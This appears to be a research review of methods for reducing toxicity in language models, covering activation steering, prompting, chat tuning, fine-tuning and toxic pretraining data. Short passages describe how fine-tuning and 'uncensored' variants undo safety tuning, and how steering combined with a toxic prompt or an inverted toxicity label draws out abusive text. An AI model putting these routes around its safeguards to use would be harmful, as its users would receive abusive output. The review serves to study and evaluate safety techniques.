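In a test of side effects, Gemma 2 2B answered 200 ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark with and without steering away from toxicity. The perplexity of its answers was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with steering at every token. With steering at half the tokens, it was 30.2 when the tokens were chosen at random and 23.9 when they were chosen by CLABS. Unnecessary steering should do the most harm on harmless requests like these. On toxic prompts, perplexity rose much less, from 8.4 to 9.8 with random tokens and to 8.6 with CLABS.

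The gap between 41.2 and 23.9 overstates the advantage of choosing which tokens to steer. Steering every token is a stronger intervention than steering half of them at the same strength, so the two figures correspond to different reductions in toxicity. Weaker steering at every token might also have preserved fluency, but the experiment didn't test this. The comparison between CLABS and random tokens is much fairer because both steer the same number of tokens by the same amount.

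Two language-model judges preferred the CLABS-steered answers to the unsteered ones in about 56% of comparisons, again with half the tokens steered. Gemma 2 2B is a base model, so many of its unsteered answers were probably poor. Eshraghi and colleagues did not test a chat-tuned model, where the same preference might not appear, since steering away from toxicity would be unlikely to make a good assistant more helpful.

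### Where prompting fails

Rodríguez and colleagues also put the instruction "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" before each prompt. This made three of the four models more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Qwen-7B's toxic fraction rose from 3.9% to 6.8%, Qwen-1.5B's from 3.0% to 4.1%, and Gemma2-2B's from 4.0% to 4.6%. DeepSeek-7B's hardly changed. A base model treats the instruction as part of the document, and a document that mentions toxicity may be more likely than average to contain some.

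The same instruction worked a little better on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, where it lowered the toxic fraction of all four models by 8% to 16%. These prompts are requests taken from conversations, so an instruction may fit more naturally before them than before half a sentence from a web page. LinEAS lowered toxicity on the same prompts by 35% to 70%.

A more elaborate prompt can do better. Eshraghi and colleagues refined theirs over several rounds into a long list of strict rules, and CFP and CLABS outperformed it only when they could steer more than a minimal share of tokens. But the prompt made Gemma 2 2B's answers to ordinary instructions worse. The judges preferred them to its answers without the prompt in only 42% and 46% of comparisons. Prompting can therefore help on base models, but its effect depends heavily on the wording and on the text that follows.

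### Comparing the results

The table lists changes relative to the unsteered model in the same study. All the studies used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and a RoBERTa classifier.

| Study | Method | Model | Checkpoint | Score | Toxicity | Quality cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Prompting | Gemma2-2B | base, by name | toxic fraction | 4.00% → 4.60% | none measurable |
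| Rodríguez and colleagues | Linear-AcT | Gemma2-2B | base, by name | toxic fraction | 4.00% → 1.60% | perplexity unchanged, MMLU −0.6 |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | LinEAS | Gemma2-2B | base, by name | toxic fraction | 4.00% → 0.73% | perplexity +0.7, MMLU −0.8 |
| *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* | AurA | Gemma2-2B | base, by name | toxic fraction | 4.17% → 2.12% | perplexity +0.2, MMLU −0.1 |
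| *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* | Linear-AcT, sequential | Gemma2-2B | base, by name | toxic fraction | 4.17% → 1.00% | perplexity +1.0, MMLU −1.6 |
| *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* | PID steering | Gemma2-2B | base, by name | toxic fraction | 4.17% → 0.51% | perplexity +1.2, MMLU −1.8 |
| *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* | Linear-AcT, sequential | Gemma2-2B | base, by name | toxic fraction | 2.93% → 0.67% | perplexity +0.2, MMLU −1.3 |
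| *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* | CHaRS | Gemma2-2B | base, by name | toxic fraction | 2.93% → 0.53% | perplexity +0.7, MMLU −2.3 |
| Eshraghi and colleagues | Random half of tokens | Gemma 2 2B | base, stated | mean score | −0.12 | perplexity +1.4 |
| Eshraghi and colleagues | CLABS, half of tokens | Gemma 2 2B | base, stated | mean score | −0.24 | perplexity +0.2 |

"Base, by name" means that the study doesn't describe the model as a base model, but it adds "Instruct" to the names of chat-tuned models, so a name without "Instruct" almost certainly refers to the base version.

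Only rows from the same study are comparable, because differences in implementation can evidently matter more than differences between methods. The first three studies ran nearly the same test on the same model, yet their toxicity figures for unsteered Gemma2-2B range from 2.93% to 4.17%. Linear-AcT reduced toxicity by 60% in one of them and by 76% or 77% in the other two. The results for CAA differ even more. When Rodríguez and colleagues applied it to all layers of Gemma2-2B, MMLU fell to 26.9%, which is close to guessing. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, MMLU stayed at 51.7%.

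The last two rows can't be compared with the others because they give changes in the mean score instead of the toxic fraction. Their perplexities are also for the model's own continuations, while those in the other rows are for Wikipedia text.

These results therefore don't show which of LinEAS, PID steering and CHaRS works best. PID steering has the lowest toxic fraction in the table, but none of the three studies compared any two of these methods. Even within a study, a lower toxic fraction often came with more damage, as with CHaRS and Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B. The comparison between CLABS and random tokens is one of the few exceptions, since CLABS did better on both toxicity and perplexity.

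## Side-by-side comparisons of base and chat-tuned models

Nearly all the steering results so far come from base models. Whether they would carry over to chat-tuned models depends partly on how much toxic text chat tuning leaves for steering to remove. Running the same test on a model before and after its developer tuned it for chat measures this most directly. In the comparisons below, chat tuning lowered measured toxicity by between a third and nine-tenths. The remaining toxicity is often too low for a standard test to show whether steering reduces it further. Ordinary fine-tuning can also bring back much of the toxicity that chat tuning removed.

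### Toxicity before and after chat tuning

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, compared four small base models from Meta and Google with the companies' own chat-tuned versions. They used 2,400 prompts: 1,000 drawn at random from RealToxicityPrompts, another 1,000 from the same set that had scored above 0.75 for severe toxicity, and 400 from a bias benchmark, with 100 each about race, gender, age and religion. Each model generated one continuation of up to 50 tokens per prompt, always selecting the most likely next token. A RoBERTa classifier scored each continuation, and a score above 0.5 counted as toxic.

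| Model | All prompts, base → chat | Severe prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% → 6.3% | 15.2% → 7.8% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% → 4.1% | 14.0% → 7.2% | 2.1% → 1.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% → 1.1% | 8.7% → 1.5% | 1.3% → 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% → 0.6% | 10.4% → 1.1% | 1.5% → 0.2% |

Between the base and chat versions, the overall toxicity rate fell by about a third for Llama-2-7B, by almost half for Llama-3.1-8B, and by 78% and 91% for the two Gemma models. Chat-tuned models therefore differ widely in how much toxicity remains, and Llama-2-7B's chat version had a higher overall rate than Gemma-2B's base version.

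These rates depend heavily on how Hawkins and colleagues set up the test. More than two-thirds of Llama-2-7B's toxic continuations before tuning came from the severe prompts, so the overall rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Their classifier detects abuse aimed at groups, such as ethnic or religious ones, so it may miss swearing and personal insults that Perspective would flag. Because they always took each model's most likely token, a continuation that a model would write one time in twenty might never appear. Sampling several continuations would probably have found more toxicity in both versions.

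On a few topics, the chat-tuned model did worse. Llama-2-7B's rate on the gender prompts rose from 7% to 15%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate on the religion prompts rose from 4% to 9%. With only 100 prompts per topic, differences of this size can easily arise by chance.

Hawkins and colleagues tested the overall differences with a Bayesian model of the toxicity scores and found a credible reduction for all four pairs. The model assumes t-distributed scores, so it gives little weight to outliers. Because most continuations score close to zero, the toxic ones are the outliers, and the analysis may mostly compare the scores of harmless text. Comparing the counts of toxic continuations avoids this problem, and it also shows that all four overall reductions are much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

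### What later fine-tuning does to the gain

Many people fine-tune open chat-tuned models further for their own purposes. Hawkins and colleagues tested how this affects toxicity by fine-tuning six chat-tuned models on Dolly, a Databricks dataset of 15,000 instructions and responses. Dolly covers tasks such as answering questions and summarising, and it contains no deliberately toxic text. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training only a small number of added weights, and made one pass through the data on a single modest graphics card.

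| Model | Base | Chat-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B lost almost all of the reduction in toxicity from chat tuning, and Gemma-2B became more toxic than its base version. Only Llama-2-7B, which had the highest toxicity rate of the six models after chat tuning, showed no credible change.

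Hawkins and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model may forget its safety training, so its toxicity should move back towards the rate of its base version. Or it may pick up patterns from the new data, so different models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar rates. The results fit the second explanation somewhat better. The six rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before fine-tuning on Dolly and narrowed to between 5.8% and 8.8% afterwards. Llama-2-7B had the most toxic base version of the four with a known base rate but the lowest rate after Dolly, while Gemma-2B had the least toxic base version and the highest rate after Dolly. However, four models are too few to settle the question, and both processes could be at work.

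They also tested 12 popular versions of these models that other people had fine-tuned and shared on Hugging Face. Eight had a higher overall rate than the model they started from and four had a lower one, though many of the differences were tiny. The largest increases were from 3.5% to 10.0% for a version of Phi-3-mini and from 1.1% to 6.7% for a version of Gemma-2B. On the severe prompts, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 7.2% to 5.7% in a version tuned for German and rose to 10.2% in one tuned for Chinese. A user could hardly have predicted these changes, and none of the 12 versions came with published safety results.

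Two of the 12 models were "uncensored", or modified to refuse fewer requests. The uncensored Llama-2-7B had a rate of 10.0%, slightly above its base version, but the uncensored Gemma-2-2B stayed at 0.8%. Chat tuning may therefore teach models to refuse requests and to avoid toxic continuations partly separately, at least in Gemma-2-2B. If so, steering that removes a model's refusals needn't make its ordinary text more toxic.

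### UniDetox on both versions of Llama 2

*UniDetox* (2025) also compares the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B. Each version wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 940 ToxiGen statements, and the open classifier Detoxify scored them. On statements about gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, which made up most of the set, toxicity probability was 0.58 for the base version and 0.39 for the chat-tuned one. That is a reduction of about a third, the same as in Hawkins and colleagues' test, although the prompts, classifier and metric were different. On statements about people with disabilities, toxicity probability was 0.49 for the base version and 0.26 for the chat-tuned one.

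UniDetox is also the name of the paper's detoxification method, which uses fine-tuning rather than steering but is useful here because the paper applied it to both versions of the model. The method first trains a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech about the main groups. It then generates new text much as decoding-time control does, by comparing the original's token probabilities with the toxic copy's, but it samples tokens in proportion to p_base/p_toxic. Suppose the original gives two tokens a probability of 6% each, and the toxic copy gives them 2% and 12%. Their weights are 3 and 0.5, so the method picks the first token six times as often as the second. To keep the text readable, it considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token under the original model. Finally, it fine-tunes the model to be detoxified on 640 of these texts.

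With strong fine-tuning, the method worked about equally well on both versions. On the disability statements, which concern groups that the hate speech did not target, toxicity probability fell from 0.49 to 0.26 for the base version and from 0.26 to 0.13 for the chat-tuned one. MMLU accuracy also fell by similar amounts, from 41.7% to 36.3% for the base version and from 43.4% to 36.3% for the chat-tuned one.

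Fine-tuning with a fifth of the learning rate but more steps had opposite effects on the toxicity of the two versions. Toxicity probability on the main groups fell slightly for the base version, from 0.58 to 0.55, but rose for the chat-tuned version, from 0.39 to 0.44. The perplexity of the chat-tuned version's output also rose, from 3.8 to 14.6, while the base version's hardly changed. A likely reason is that GPT-2's text reads like ordinary web pages. Training on it may have moved the chat-tuned model back towards that style and undone some of its chat tuning before the detoxifying effect was strong enough to compensate.

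The same text, at the same settings, made one version less toxic and the other more toxic. Adding a steering vector is a different kind of intervention, but this result is a good reason not to assume that a method tuned on a base model will have the same effect on its chat-tuned version.

### The floor effect

A test needs some toxic output to detect a reduction. To compare two toxic fractions p₁ and p₂, each from n continuations, a researcher can divide their difference by its standard error:

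z = (p₁ − p₂)/√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Suppose a steering method halves the number of toxic continuations on 1,000 prompts. If 10% of continuations are toxic without steering, the count falls from 100 to 50, and z is about 4.3. If 1% are toxic, the count falls from 10 to 5, and z is only about 1.3. Steering is equally effective in both cases, but only the first z exceeds the conventional threshold of about 2 for a result unlikely to be due to chance.

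Using the same prompts for both runs is of limited help, because a paired test uses only the prompts whose result changed. In the best case, steering makes five toxic continuations harmless and no harmless one toxic. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would still go the same way about 6% of the time.

The number of prompts needed grows quickly as the starting rate falls. For an 80% chance of detecting a halving with the formula above, a researcher needs about 430 prompts per run at a starting rate of 10%, about 4,700 at 1%, and about 23,500 at 0.2%. Chat-tuned Gemma-2-2B had a rate of 0.2% on the random prompts, with two toxic continuations out of 1,000. Even a perfect steering method could only reduce this count from two to zero, which could easily happen by chance.

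In Hawkins and colleagues' study, chat tuning clearly reduced toxicity in all four models overall, but on the random prompts the reduction was clear only for Gemma-2-2B (z of about 3.2). For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2B, z was about 2, and Llama-2-7B's rate rose slightly. This reflects a floor effect, since the base models' rates on these prompts were already only 1.3% to 2.2%. A test with 1,000 random prompts can barely detect the effect of a developer's full chat tuning, so it is unlikely to detect a modest further reduction from steering.

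Classifier errors make the problem worse. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless text and flags 1% of a chat-tuned model's continuations overall. About half of the flagged continuations are then false alarms, so steering that removed all the real toxicity would appear only 50% effective.

Harder prompts can raise the starting rate, but not for every model. On the severe prompts, Llama-2-7B's chat version had a rate of 7.8%, high enough to see a halving clearly with 1,000 prompts. Chat-tuned Gemma-2-2B reached only 1.1%. Taking more continuations of each prompt also helps. In *UniDetox*, with 25 continuations per prompt, the chat-tuned model's toxicity probability of 0.39 could result from as little as 2% of its continuations being toxic.

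A null result on a chat-tuned model could therefore mean that the steering has no effect, or that it works well on the few toxic continuations that remain after chat tuning.

### Sentence fragments and chat templates

A base model learned to complete sentence fragments, but a chat-tuned model learned to reply to messages. Given the fragment "The fans were furious because the referee was a complete", a base model might supply an insult. A chat-tuned model might do the same, or it might point out that the sentence seems cut off, ask what happened in the match, or decline to insult the referee. The last three replies would all score close to zero for toxicity, although none of them continues the text.

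How a chat-tuned model responds depends partly on its chat template. This is the fixed pattern of markers that the software puts around each message to show where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. Chat tuning normally uses the template throughout, so a researcher has to decide how to fit a fragment into it, and there are several options:

- Leave the template out and give the model the bare fragment. This makes the task the same for both versions, but it puts the chat-tuned model in an unfamiliar situation, where it may act more like a base model than it would in use.
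- Send the fragment as a user's message. This is closer to real use, but the model may reply to the fragment instead of continuing it.
- Ask the model to continue the fragment, and place the fragment at the start of its reply. The model is then likely to continue the text, but the result also depends on how it responds to the request.

A chat-tuned model can score much lower on toxicity than its base model, even if its continuations are just as toxic, if it often replies without continuing the text. Suppose 4% of a base model's continuations are toxic. Its chat-tuned version continues the text for only 30% of prompts and gives a harmless comment or refusal for the rest. If 4% of its continuations are also toxic, its measured rate is 0.3 × 4% = 1.2%. Measured toxicity has fallen by 70%, but only because the model continues the text less often. Users might welcome that change, but it differs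 from learning to write less toxic continuations. A study can separate the two by reporting the share of replies that continue the text and the toxic fraction among those replies.

A classifier may also err in the other direction by flagging a response that quotes part of an offensive prompt while objecting to it. This would make a careful chat-tuned model seem more toxic than one that changes the subject.

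Hawkins and colleagues don't mention a chat template. If they gave every model the text fragments without one, the chat-tuned models may be less toxic in actual use than the results suggest. If they used templates, some of the reduction in toxicity may come from replies that didn't continue the text. The format might also explain part of the rise in toxicity after fine-tuning on Dolly, since fine-tuning in a different format could change how often a model continues a fragment. We can't tell which of these explanations is right from the toxicity rates alone.

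Small changes at the start of a reply can have large effects. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding the word "To" to the end of each prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on mathematical reasoning by 10 to 11 percentage points. A steering experiment should therefore use exactly the same format with and without steering, and a comparison of base and chat-tuned models should ideally report results for more than one format.

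### Safety instructions

*UniDetox* also tested putting a safety instruction before each ToxiGen statement. The short instruction began "Generate text that is respectful, neutral, and safe", and the long one listed many kinds of text to avoid. On the main groups, the base Llama-2-7B had a toxicity probability of 0.58 without an instruction, 0.60 with the short one and 0.58 with the long one. The instructions made almost no difference to Falcon-7B, another base model. They lowered OPT-6.7B's toxicity probability from 0.78 to 0.67 with the short instruction and 0.73 with the long one, although an earlier test found that prompting made OPT more toxic.

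One of the two instructions lowered the chat-tuned Llama-2-7B's toxicity probability from 0.39 to 0.32, but neither lowered its score on the statements about people with disabilities.

Prompting is a stronger baseline for steering on chat-tuned models than on base models, which were never trained to follow instructions. A steering method may beat prompting on a base model only because the model follows the prompt poorly. On a chat-tuned model, a fair comparison tests steering against a well-written instruction placed where a developer would normally put it, usually the system prompt.

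### Steering towards toxicity in summaries

The floor effect makes it hard to test steering away from toxicity on a chat-tuned model, but steering towards toxicity can still show whether a vector works. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested both directions on 13 models as they summarised news articles, chat conversations and scientific papers. The models came from Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 3 families and had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters.

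They calculated their vectors as differences of averages, as in CAA. They had an older Claude model write pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts with the same content, and used 100 pairs to calculate the toxicity vector. They made similar vectors for other properties, including sentiment, and added each one at strengths from −5 to 5.

Steering away from toxicity had no measurable effect, because the unsteered summaries already scored close to zero. Steering towards toxicity did almost nothing below a strength of about 2. The results for the smallest Llama model on news articles are typical. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and toxicity from 0 to 1:

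| Steering strength | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

The steering that produced toxicity at a strength of 2 also made the text less readable. Across the models, strong steering towards toxicity tended to produce loops of abusive words instead of toxic summaries. One summary from the smallest Llama model was the same swear word repeated over and over. Text quality also fell faster with the toxicity vector than with the others, and for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it was declining noticeably above a strength of 1. The two main classifiers gave the smallest model's broken output at a strength of 2 conflicting toxicity scores of 0.27 and 0.04.

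Strong steering in the non-toxic direction also made the text incoherent. The same small model produced a string of words such as "positive", "happy" and "supportive", joined by repeated "and"s, while its toxicity score remained at zero.

Steering worked much better when combined with a prompt that asked for toxic language. When Braun and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, moderate steering raised toxicity strongly only with such a prompt, and the text didn't break down completely. The model could evidently still write toxic summaries, but neither the prompt nor moderate steering alone reliably produced them.

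Braun and colleagues attribute the models' resistance to toxicity steering to safety training. This is plausible, but they report no comparison between base and chat-tuned versions and don't clearly state which they used. They call the 8-billion-parameter Llama model "safety-tuned" but also use names such as "Llama-3.1-8B" and "Llama-3.2-1B", which are Meta's names for base models. If these names are accurate, safety training after pretraining can't explain the Llama results.

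At least two explanations other than safety training are possible. Summaries of news and scientific papers are rarely abusive, so a base model might also be hard to steer toward writing a toxic one. The properties may also need different strengths because their vectors have different lengths. A strength of 1 adds the whole difference between two averages, and relative to the model's activations, this difference may be large for sentiment and small for toxicity. A good way to test the safety-training explanation would be to take the base and chat-tuned versions of the same model, derive a separate toxicity vector for each, add the vectors at matched lengths, and see whether the chat-tuned version needs stronger steering before it writes coherent toxic text.

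### Moving vectors between versions

A base model writes toxic text more readily than its chat-tuned version, which makes it convenient for deriving and testing a toxicity vector. The vector would be more useful in practice if it also worked after chat tuning. The two versions have activations of the same size, so a researcher can take a vector from one and add it to the other's activations. The studies described here tested this for instruction following and mathematics but didn't measure toxicity, so they show only that a vector can sometimes still work after the transfer.

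Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, derived vectors for instructions about format, such as answering in lowercase or in a particular language. They gave a model the same request with and without the instruction, and averaged the difference in activations at the last token of the prompt. Instead of using one fixed strength, they calculated

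c = z̄ − h·u

where u is the steering vector scaled to a length of 1, h is the current activation, and z̄ is the average value of h·u on prompts that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 8 and the current activation has a value of 3, the method adds 5 units of u. If the value is already 8, it adds nothing.

Stolfo and colleagues then took vectors from the chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added them to the base versions. The base models followed the format instructions more often, whether or not the prompt also stated the instruction. On the 2B model, the chat-tuned version's vectors worked better than the base model's own. The researchers had expected something like this, because a model trained to follow instructions may represent them more clearly. A vector for short answers from the chat-tuned 9B model also worked in its base version, where stronger steering made the output shorter.

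Sinii and colleagues found that transfer worked better in the opposite direction. They trained their vectors with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to math problems, and added one vector at each layer. To measure transfer, they divided the gain from another model's vectors by the gain from the model's own vectors. If a model scores 40 without vectors, 50 with its own and 47 with borrowed ones, the result is 7/10 = 0.7.

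| Model family | Base vectors in the chat-tuned model | Chat-tuned vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

In the chat-tuned models, the base models' vectors produced more than half of the gain that the chat-tuned models' own vectors did, while in the base models, the chat-tuned models' vectors produced only about a quarter to two-fifths of the gain from the base models' own. Perhaps a base model's vectors have to produce all the behavior needed for a good solution, whereas a chat-tuned model's vectors can build on behavior the model has already learned from chat tuning. These ratios can also make small effects look large. If a chat-tuned model gains only two points from its own vectors, a ratio of 0.94 means a gain of 1.88 points from the base model's vectors.

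Vectors transferred from the specialised mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B made the chat-tuned version worse at mathematics, with a ratio of −0.34. A vector therefore won't necessarily have a similar effect in two models, even if both derive from the same base model.

Toxicity may be a harder case than format or mathematics because developers often train chat models to avoid abusive text, but don't usually train them to avoid lowercase text or correct solutions. A toxicity vector from a base model might still align with toxic text in the chat-tuned version but have much less influence on that version's output.

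## Training experiments that vary the toxic text a base model has seen

The experiments so far changed the activations, prompt or weights of a finished model. A developer can also intervene earlier, by deciding how much toxic text to include in pretraining. A base model imitates its training text, which is a reason to leave toxic text out. But a model that has seen a lot of toxic text may also represent toxicity more clearly, which could make it easier to steer away from toxicity. In the main test of this idea, on small models, extra toxic text made steering much more effective on ToxiGen prompts. On RealToxicityPrompts, most of the benefit disappears when the models are compared at equal damage.

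### Filtering and labelling toxic text

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections from C4, a collection of web pages, and the Pile, which adds books, code and other sources. For some models, they removed every document that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold. Stricter filtering made the models write less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising toxic text and at answering unrelated questions. Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 kept 76% of C4 and lowered question-answering performance by 2% on average.

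Losing a quarter of the training text might explain some of that decline. But Longpre and colleagues also tried the opposite filter, removing the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores. Question answering improved by 1.7%, and this model recognised toxicity better than any of the others, which a smaller dataset can't explain.

A developer can also keep the toxic text and label it. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) scored the toxicity of their training text in samples of 2,000 tokens, about 4% of which were toxic. Their MEDA method put a score such as "toxicity: 0.1" before some of the samples, and their INST method used a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." When testing the models, they put the non-toxic label before each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts.

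Across four training set-ups with models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, INST lowered toxicity probability by 61% on average, compared with 17% for filtering. The gap was just as large for a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Most of INST's benefit depended on the label being in the prompt, so the training had mainly taught the models to write as the label indicated. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that a user could get toxic text by using the toxic label instead.

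Filtering didn't make these models worse at detecting offensive text, probably because the researchers replaced each toxic sample with a non-toxic one, which kept the amount of training text the same. When they removed toxic documents without replacing them, detection got 8% worse. How much filtering harms detection may therefore depend partly on what a developer puts in place of the removed text.

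### Entanglement

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, propose adding unlabeled toxic text to the training data and using later steps, such as steering, to suppress toxic output. Their argument starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The directions for different features then have to overlap, so steering along one also changes others.

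They measure this overlap with the entanglement of a feature i:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product of two such directions is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line. A feature's entanglement is therefore its largest overlap with any other feature.

Suppose a model has to fit three features into two dimensions. If it spaces them evenly, 120 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. It could instead put toxicity at 90 degrees and the other two features at 10 and −10 degrees. Toxicity's entanglement would then fall to 0.17, while that of the other two would rise to 0.94. Steering by 4 units along the toxicity direction would shift the activation by about 0.7 units along each of the other directions, instead of the 2 units it would with even spacing.

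Li and colleagues used a tiny transformer to test how entanglement depends on training data. They trained it on sequences from three random processes that all used the same four symbols. This gave the model 12 distinct sequences to represent in a residual stream with only four dimensions. For N features in M dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)) or more, which is 0.43 for N = 12 and M = 4.

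The researchers made one of the three processes rare in the training data and trained the transformer ten times on each mixture. Features of the common processes had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Features of the rare process were more entangled when it was rarest, but their entanglement fell toward that level when the researchers added more data from the process. By analogy, a model trained on filtered text may represent toxicity with a direction that overlaps heavily with unrelated concepts, so steering along it would do more damage.

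The toy experiment supports only part of this argument. Additional data made the rare features about as distinct as the others, not more, and the researchers didn't steer the toy model. In their larger models, they measured probe accuracy instead of entanglement, but a probe can separate toxic from non-toxic text very well along a direction that still overlaps with other features.

### Olmo-1B with added 4chan text

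For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used the same amount of clean text from C4 for every version and varied how much they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the training text. The researchers trained each version twice, on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

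The added text did little harm to general ability. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52%. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of training text, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. These MMLU scores are all fairly close to guessing, so they could hardly have fallen much.

The researchers then trained a probe on each attention head to classify 8,960 ToxiGen statements as toxic or not. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the 25% model than in the clean one (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 25% model also had more heads with especially accurate probes. This difference matters more for steering because inference-time intervention (ITI) changes only the heads with the most accurate probes.

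They also listed the 50 tokens most closely aligned with each model's toxicity direction, and counted 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the model trained on 4chan. This is weak evidence, since the difference could easily be due to chance. The 4chan model's list also includes "Jew" and "Jews", so steering away from this direction might make a model less likely to mention Jewish people at all.

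### Steering at equal loss

Li and colleagues steered 30 attention heads in each model with ITI, at strengths of 4, 8 and 12. They used 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100. To measure the damage from steering, they calculated the models' cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text. This loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 2.60 corresponds to a perplexity of about 13.5, and 3.23 to about 25.

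| Model | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

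Without steering, the 10% model was much more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic than the clean model at each steering strength. On RealToxicityPrompts, strong steering lowered the clean model's score from 31.15 to 13.33 and the 10% model's from 46.08 to 7.11.

But strong steering also raised the 10% model's loss by 0.61, more than twice the increase of 0.28 in the clean model. The same strength setting was evidently a stronger intervention in the 10% model. One possible reason is that ITI scales each shift by how much a head's activations normally vary along the steering direction, and they may vary more in a model trained on a wider range of toxic text.

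The two models should therefore be compared at the same loss. Their losses are nearly equal when the 10% model is steered at medium strength (2.85) and the clean model is steered strongly (2.88). At these settings, the 10% model had no clear advantage on RealToxicityPrompts, where it scored 14.28 and the clean model scored 13.33. It still had a large advantage on ToxiGen, where it scored 8.19 and the clean model scored 19.82.

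Drawing straight lines between the clean model's results gives a rough estimate of its toxicity at exactly the same loss as the 10% model:

| Loss | Test | 10% toxic | Clean, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | RealToxicityPrompts | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| 2.65 | ToxiGen | 16.3 | 34.5 |
| 2.85 | RealToxicityPrompts | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| 2.85 | ToxiGen | 8.2 | 21.4 |

Toxic pretraining lowers the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts by a few points with weak steering and by almost nothing with medium steering. The benefit can't be estimated for the 10% model's lowest score, 7.11, because the researchers didn't steer the clean model to the same loss, 3.23. If the clean model's toxicity kept falling at even half the rate it did between medium and strong steering, it would reach about 5.6 at that loss.

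The choice of 4chan may explain why the benefit on ToxiGen is so much larger. The posts came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where minority groups are a frequent target, and ToxiGen consists of statements about such groups. RealToxicityPrompts covers a wider range of toxic text, including swearing and sexual content. The researchers also trained their probes on ToxiGen statements. If they used the same probes to choose the heads and steering directions, the ToxiGen evaluation partly tested the method on the kind of data used to develop it.

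The finding that 10% is the best proportion of toxic text is also uncertain. On ToxiGen, toxicity after steering fell as the proportion of 4chan text increased to 10%, then rose again but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues compared the models at equal strength settings, not at equal loss, so the best proportion might be different if steering damaged the models equally. They also chose the 10% model partly because it did best on ToxiGen, so its ToxiGen results are somewhat optimistic.

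The models kept getting better at recognising toxic text as its share of the training data rose beyond 10%, so their ability to recognise it doesn't explain this pattern. Better recognition may help steering up to a point, but something else must have made the models harder to steer at higher proportions.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and adversarial prompts

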